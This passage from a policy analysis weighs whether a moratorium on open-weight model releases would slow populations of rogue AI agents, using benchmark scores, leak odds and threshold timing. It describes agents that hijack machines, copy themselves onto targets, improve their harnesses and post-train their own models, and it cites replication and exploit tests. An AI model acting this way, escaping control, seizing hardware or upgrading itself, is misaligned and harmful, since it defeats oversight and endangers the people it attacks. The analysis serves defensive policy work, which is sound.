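| Removal of new hacking skill from every release | 14 points in general, none in hacking | 8 points in general, 22 in hacking |
| Complete stop | None | 22 points |

A two-week delay would hold rogue agents back by about half a point, much less than the uncertainty in a typical model's score. A complete stop would hold them back by 14 points. The resulting gap of 22 points is about the same as the gap in Epoch's September table between Claude Fable 5, then the highest-scoring model, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from August 2025.

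A moratorium would not make the agents weaker. A population that takes one to two months to adopt a new model would even gain another point or two from the last models released before the moratorium. The gap between the agents and closed models would widen only because closed models improve. That would help a company that defends itself with a closed model, but not a person whom the agents can already harm.

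The frontier may also move faster than 14 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above the previous record and higher than the trend predicted. A population of rogue agents that had adopted Kimi K3 in the summer and nothing since would have fallen from about 5 points behind the best closed model to about 17 points behind in under four months. Epoch changed its scoring method in the meantime, but this moved scores by only about a point. If closed models kept up their pace from June to November, a one-year moratorium would leave a gap of about 35 points. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2's score is a single data point.

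Developers could keep training models during a temporary moratorium on open releases. If they published everything on the day it ended, the best open model would immediately be as capable as it would have been without the moratorium. Rogue agents would get a model finished on the first day of a one-year moratorium a year late, and one finished on the last day almost on time. Open models would remain less capable after the moratorium only if it had made some developers slow down or give up, which is plausible for companies that use open releases to win customers.

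### Further training of published models

If new releases stopped, people could still train the models they have already downloaded. GLM-5.3 shows how much such a model can still improve. Z.ai made it from GLM-5.2's base through post-training alone and announced it 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.2 solved 39 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can build working exploits, within a six-hour limit, and GLM-5.3 solved 130, according to Z.ai's model card. The score on ExploitBench also more than doubled. GLM-5.3 improved on professional work too, scoring 1,769 on GDPval-AA compared with 1,508 for GLM-5.2. Artificial Analysis ran GDPval-AA, while Z.ai ran the two hacking benchmarks itself.

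Broader tests of hacking suggest a smaller gain. AISI and CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with a closed model from February 2026, and Barry's estimate, counted back from August, matches GLM-5.3 with closed models from January or February. The gain can't be measured exactly from these results because the three used different tests, but post-training may have greatly improved exploit building and improved other hacking skills only a little. The gain in exploit building seems real, since Anthropic's researchers also found GLM-5.3 nearly as good at it as Mythos Preview.

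DeepSeek's V4 Pro gives a rough idea of how much general capability post-training can add. The April version scores 149.24 in Epoch's September table and the August version scores 155.18, a rise of 5.9 points in 111 days. DeepSeek kept the model's name, which suggests it trained the same base further, although the table doesn't confirm this. If someone not covered by the moratorium improved a published model by a similar amount once during the year, the final gap would be about 16 points instead of 22.

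But Z.ai and DeepSeek are large developers with their own staff, training data and computing power, and others would find the work harder. Even OpenAI's researchers hardly improved gpt-oss-120b at hacking. Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face lists 37 quantized versions and only three fine-tuned ones. Outsiders therefore seem to put far more effort into making such a large model fit smaller machines than into making it more capable.

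A rogue population could also try to do the training itself. On PostTrainBench, which tests whether an agent can improve a base model through post-training, GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 and GLM-5.3 scored 39.8. Published models evidently have some of the necessary skill, and it is growing. But full training of a model with 753 billion parameters takes several times as much memory as running it, and a population short of hardware would have to take that memory away from agents that earn money.

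A moratorium would therefore have to cover modified versions as well as new models. Governments can find a dozen AI companies, but they would find it much harder to identify a person who uploads an improved GLM-5.3 under a false name.

### Better use of the same weights

Agents can also get more out of a model without changing it, by improving its harness. In Air and colleagues' replication tests, a harness that prevented every failure after the agent took control of its target would have raised the rate of successful copying from 33% to 58% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 19% to 64% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. These figures are upper limits, since no real harness would prevent every failure, but many of the failures were ordinary software problems.

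Better software could also let rogue agents break into new targets. GLM-5.3 failed to break into Chrome in tests by Ament and colleagues, but Bogaart and colleagues write that better prompting might be enough for it to succeed.

More computing per task helps less than post-training did. On ExploitGym, tripling the time limit from two hours to six raised the number of tasks GLM-5.2 solved from 29 to 39 and the number GLM-5.3 solved from 105 to 130, gains of about a third and a quarter. At either time limit, post-training more than tripled the GLM model's total. Kimi K3 went from 36 to 70, and the extra time probably helped it more because it is slow and had written much less text than GLM-5.3 by the end of two hours.

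To spend three times as much computing on each task, a population would need more income, fewer agents or cheaper machines. Machines had not become cheaper by late 2026. By Sarı's price index, the same money rented about 16% less time on H100-generation processors than two years earlier. But Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. This growth gives rogue agents more machines to hijack, and it may eventually lower the rent of older ones.

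Smaller models could matter more than cheaper machines. A moratorium that applies only above some level of capability would let developers keep publishing small models until they reached the limit. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which fits on a gaming card at 4 bits per parameter, scores 145.03 in Epoch AI's September table, 12 points below Kimi K3. If the limit were at K3's level, agents on gaming cards could gain those 12 points during the moratorium. Epoch found in 2025 that models for such cards match the frontier within a year, though later forecasts suggest it will take longer.

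If a moratorium still allowed small models to catch up with larger public ones, the most capable rogue agents would get no better, but there could be many more of them. If a model the size of Qwen3.6-27B became as good as GLM-5.3, a population of agents could grow about thirtyfold on the same budget without losing capability. To prevent that, a moratorium would have to cover improvements in small models even when larger models of the same ability were already public.

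### Leaked and stolen weights

If someone stole a leading closed model and published it, a population of rogue agents that could run it would close the whole gap at once. By the arithmetic above, the gap is 8 points at the start of a stop and 22 a year later. A stop therefore makes each theft more valuable to rogue agents, and probably to the thieves.

Nobody has a good estimate of how likely a leading closed model is to leak, although at least one hacker has tried to reach an unreleased Claude model. If, for illustration, the chance were 10% each year, a moratorium would have a 90% chance of lasting one year without a leak and a 59% chance of lasting five. Long moratoriums therefore depend much more on the security of closed developers than short ones do.

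### When only some developers stop

If even one developer kept publishing open-weight models during a moratorium, rogue agents could keep upgrading, though only as fast as that developer's best models improved. A moratorium by American developers alone would change almost nothing, because most of the capable open models are Chinese, as Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026).

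If only Chinese developers stopped releasing open-weight models, the best one available would stay at the same level until a developer elsewhere caught up. In Epoch's September table, Kimi K3 scores 157.33, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 143.11 and Google's Gemma 4 31B scores 142.40. At 14 points a year, developers outside China would have needed about a year to reach K3's level. The table also lists Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, at 150.17, but doesn't record which models are open. If Inkling-Small is open, they would have needed about six months.

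Raschka's count from 3 December suggests a shorter wait, since it puts Amazon's Ergo only 84 days behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Amazon or another developer outside China kept up that pace, a permanent stop by every Chinese developer in December would have kept the agents at the same level for about three months. They would then have resumed upgrading, but about three months later than they otherwise would have, leaving them a little over 3 points behind. This newer estimate is the better guide because it includes a strong American model that came out after Epoch compiled its table.

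A moratorium could hold rogue agents down for longer if American companies release open models irregularly. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes American open releases as voluntary one-offs that other companies can't plan around. Amazon, for example, might not release another open model for a long time after Ergo. Some developers elsewhere also learn from Chinese models or build on them, and would progress more slowly without new ones.

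But a Chinese stop would also leave many customers looking for a new supplier, which would give other developers a reason to publish more. The Manhattan Institute proposes to encourage them by letting American AI companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law. In return, the companies would agree to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. This policy would shorten the effect of a Chinese stop, although the evaluations might keep the most dangerous models from rogue agents.

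In late 2026, China didn't look about to stop open-weight releases. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have been predicting a stop since January 2025 and that the releases have kept coming. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source and to ensure that AI stays secure and controllable. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the October export proposal as a sign that Beijing can shut off the supply but doesn't intend to now.

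### Which thresholds a stop can affect

For harms that depend on absolute capability, the date of a stop matters as much as its length. Let x be the date on which an open model would cross some dangerous threshold if nobody interfered. Suppose a stop begins on date s and lasts for a time T, and that developers publish everything they have when it ends. The stop then postpones the crossing by

s + T − x if s ≤ x < s + T, and by nothing otherwise

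A moratorium gains the most time if it begins when an open model is just about to cross the threshold. It makes no difference if an open model has already crossed the threshold, or if none would have crossed it until after the moratorium ended.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test of closed models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with modern defences and no deliberate way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took administrative control of the company's research systems in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

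This skill would be useful to a rogue population that hijacks its machines, because companies with many GPUs probably defend them better than the easy targets in the replication tests were defended. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. If open models trail by six to seven months in hacking, one would match Astra's hacking ability in March or April 2027. A one-year moratorium starting on 1 January 2027 would postpone that by nine or ten months, and a two-week delay would postpone it by two weeks. A one-year moratorium starting in June 2027 would probably come too late.

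The test was easier than an attack on a real company. No person or AI system responded to the intrusion, AISI had to turn off one of Windows' main protections, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The real threshold may therefore be further off. If so, a moratorium starting in January 2027 could end before any open model reached it.

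Published models have already crossed other thresholds. However long a moratorium lasted, rogue agents could keep using GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox's published fixes into attacks until Mozilla shipped its fixes fast enough to prevent it. A moratorium also can't prevent a population of rogue agents from forming if a published model can already sustain one.

### The case for a stop and the case against

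The best reason for a moratorium is that developers can't take back weights once they have published them. If the moratorium turns out to have been unnecessary, they can release the weights a year later, and people will have lost a year's use of them. A mistaken release would matter most in biology, where a single upgrade could let a population of rogue agents do a new kind of harm, and where stockpiling medicines or restricting ingredients can take many months.

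Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that the hacking ability of models, and before long their biological ability, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm", as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open models with leading hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, so Brockman has more to gain from the warning than Yao, whose company publishes open models itself.

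A moratorium would also help on the relative view, since the agents would fall further behind the companies and governments they face. Anyone who expects capable rogue agents to mostly lose to more capable defenders should welcome a larger gap, as long as the defenders can use the better models.

A serious objection to a moratorium is that it would leave many defenders with the same old models as the agents, because they depend on open models, as The Next Web reports Hugging Face did in July. It would hold back honest users from its first day, while its benefits would depend on a threshold happening to fall within it, and nobody knows where most of these thresholds are.

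Coverage is the other main weakness. A one-year stop would gain the full 14 points only if every leading open developer in China, the United States and Europe complied, no closed model leaked, and nobody made much progress with the weights already public. If Chinese developers stopped and American ones didn't, the gain would shrink to about 3 points. At the end of the year, a surviving population could download the models that developers had held back and catch up completely within a month or two. The stop would have been worthwhile only if people had used the time to strengthen their defences, and people have a poor record of keeping software up to date.

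Both arguments are stronger for some thresholds than for others. Closed models usually cross a threshold months before open ones do, which gives testers advance warning, as AISI had with Zero Energy. A moratorium that began after such a warning and covered only models with the skill in question would restrict honest users less than a general one, and would be more likely to be in force when it was needed. It would still work only if every developer able to publish such a model took part.
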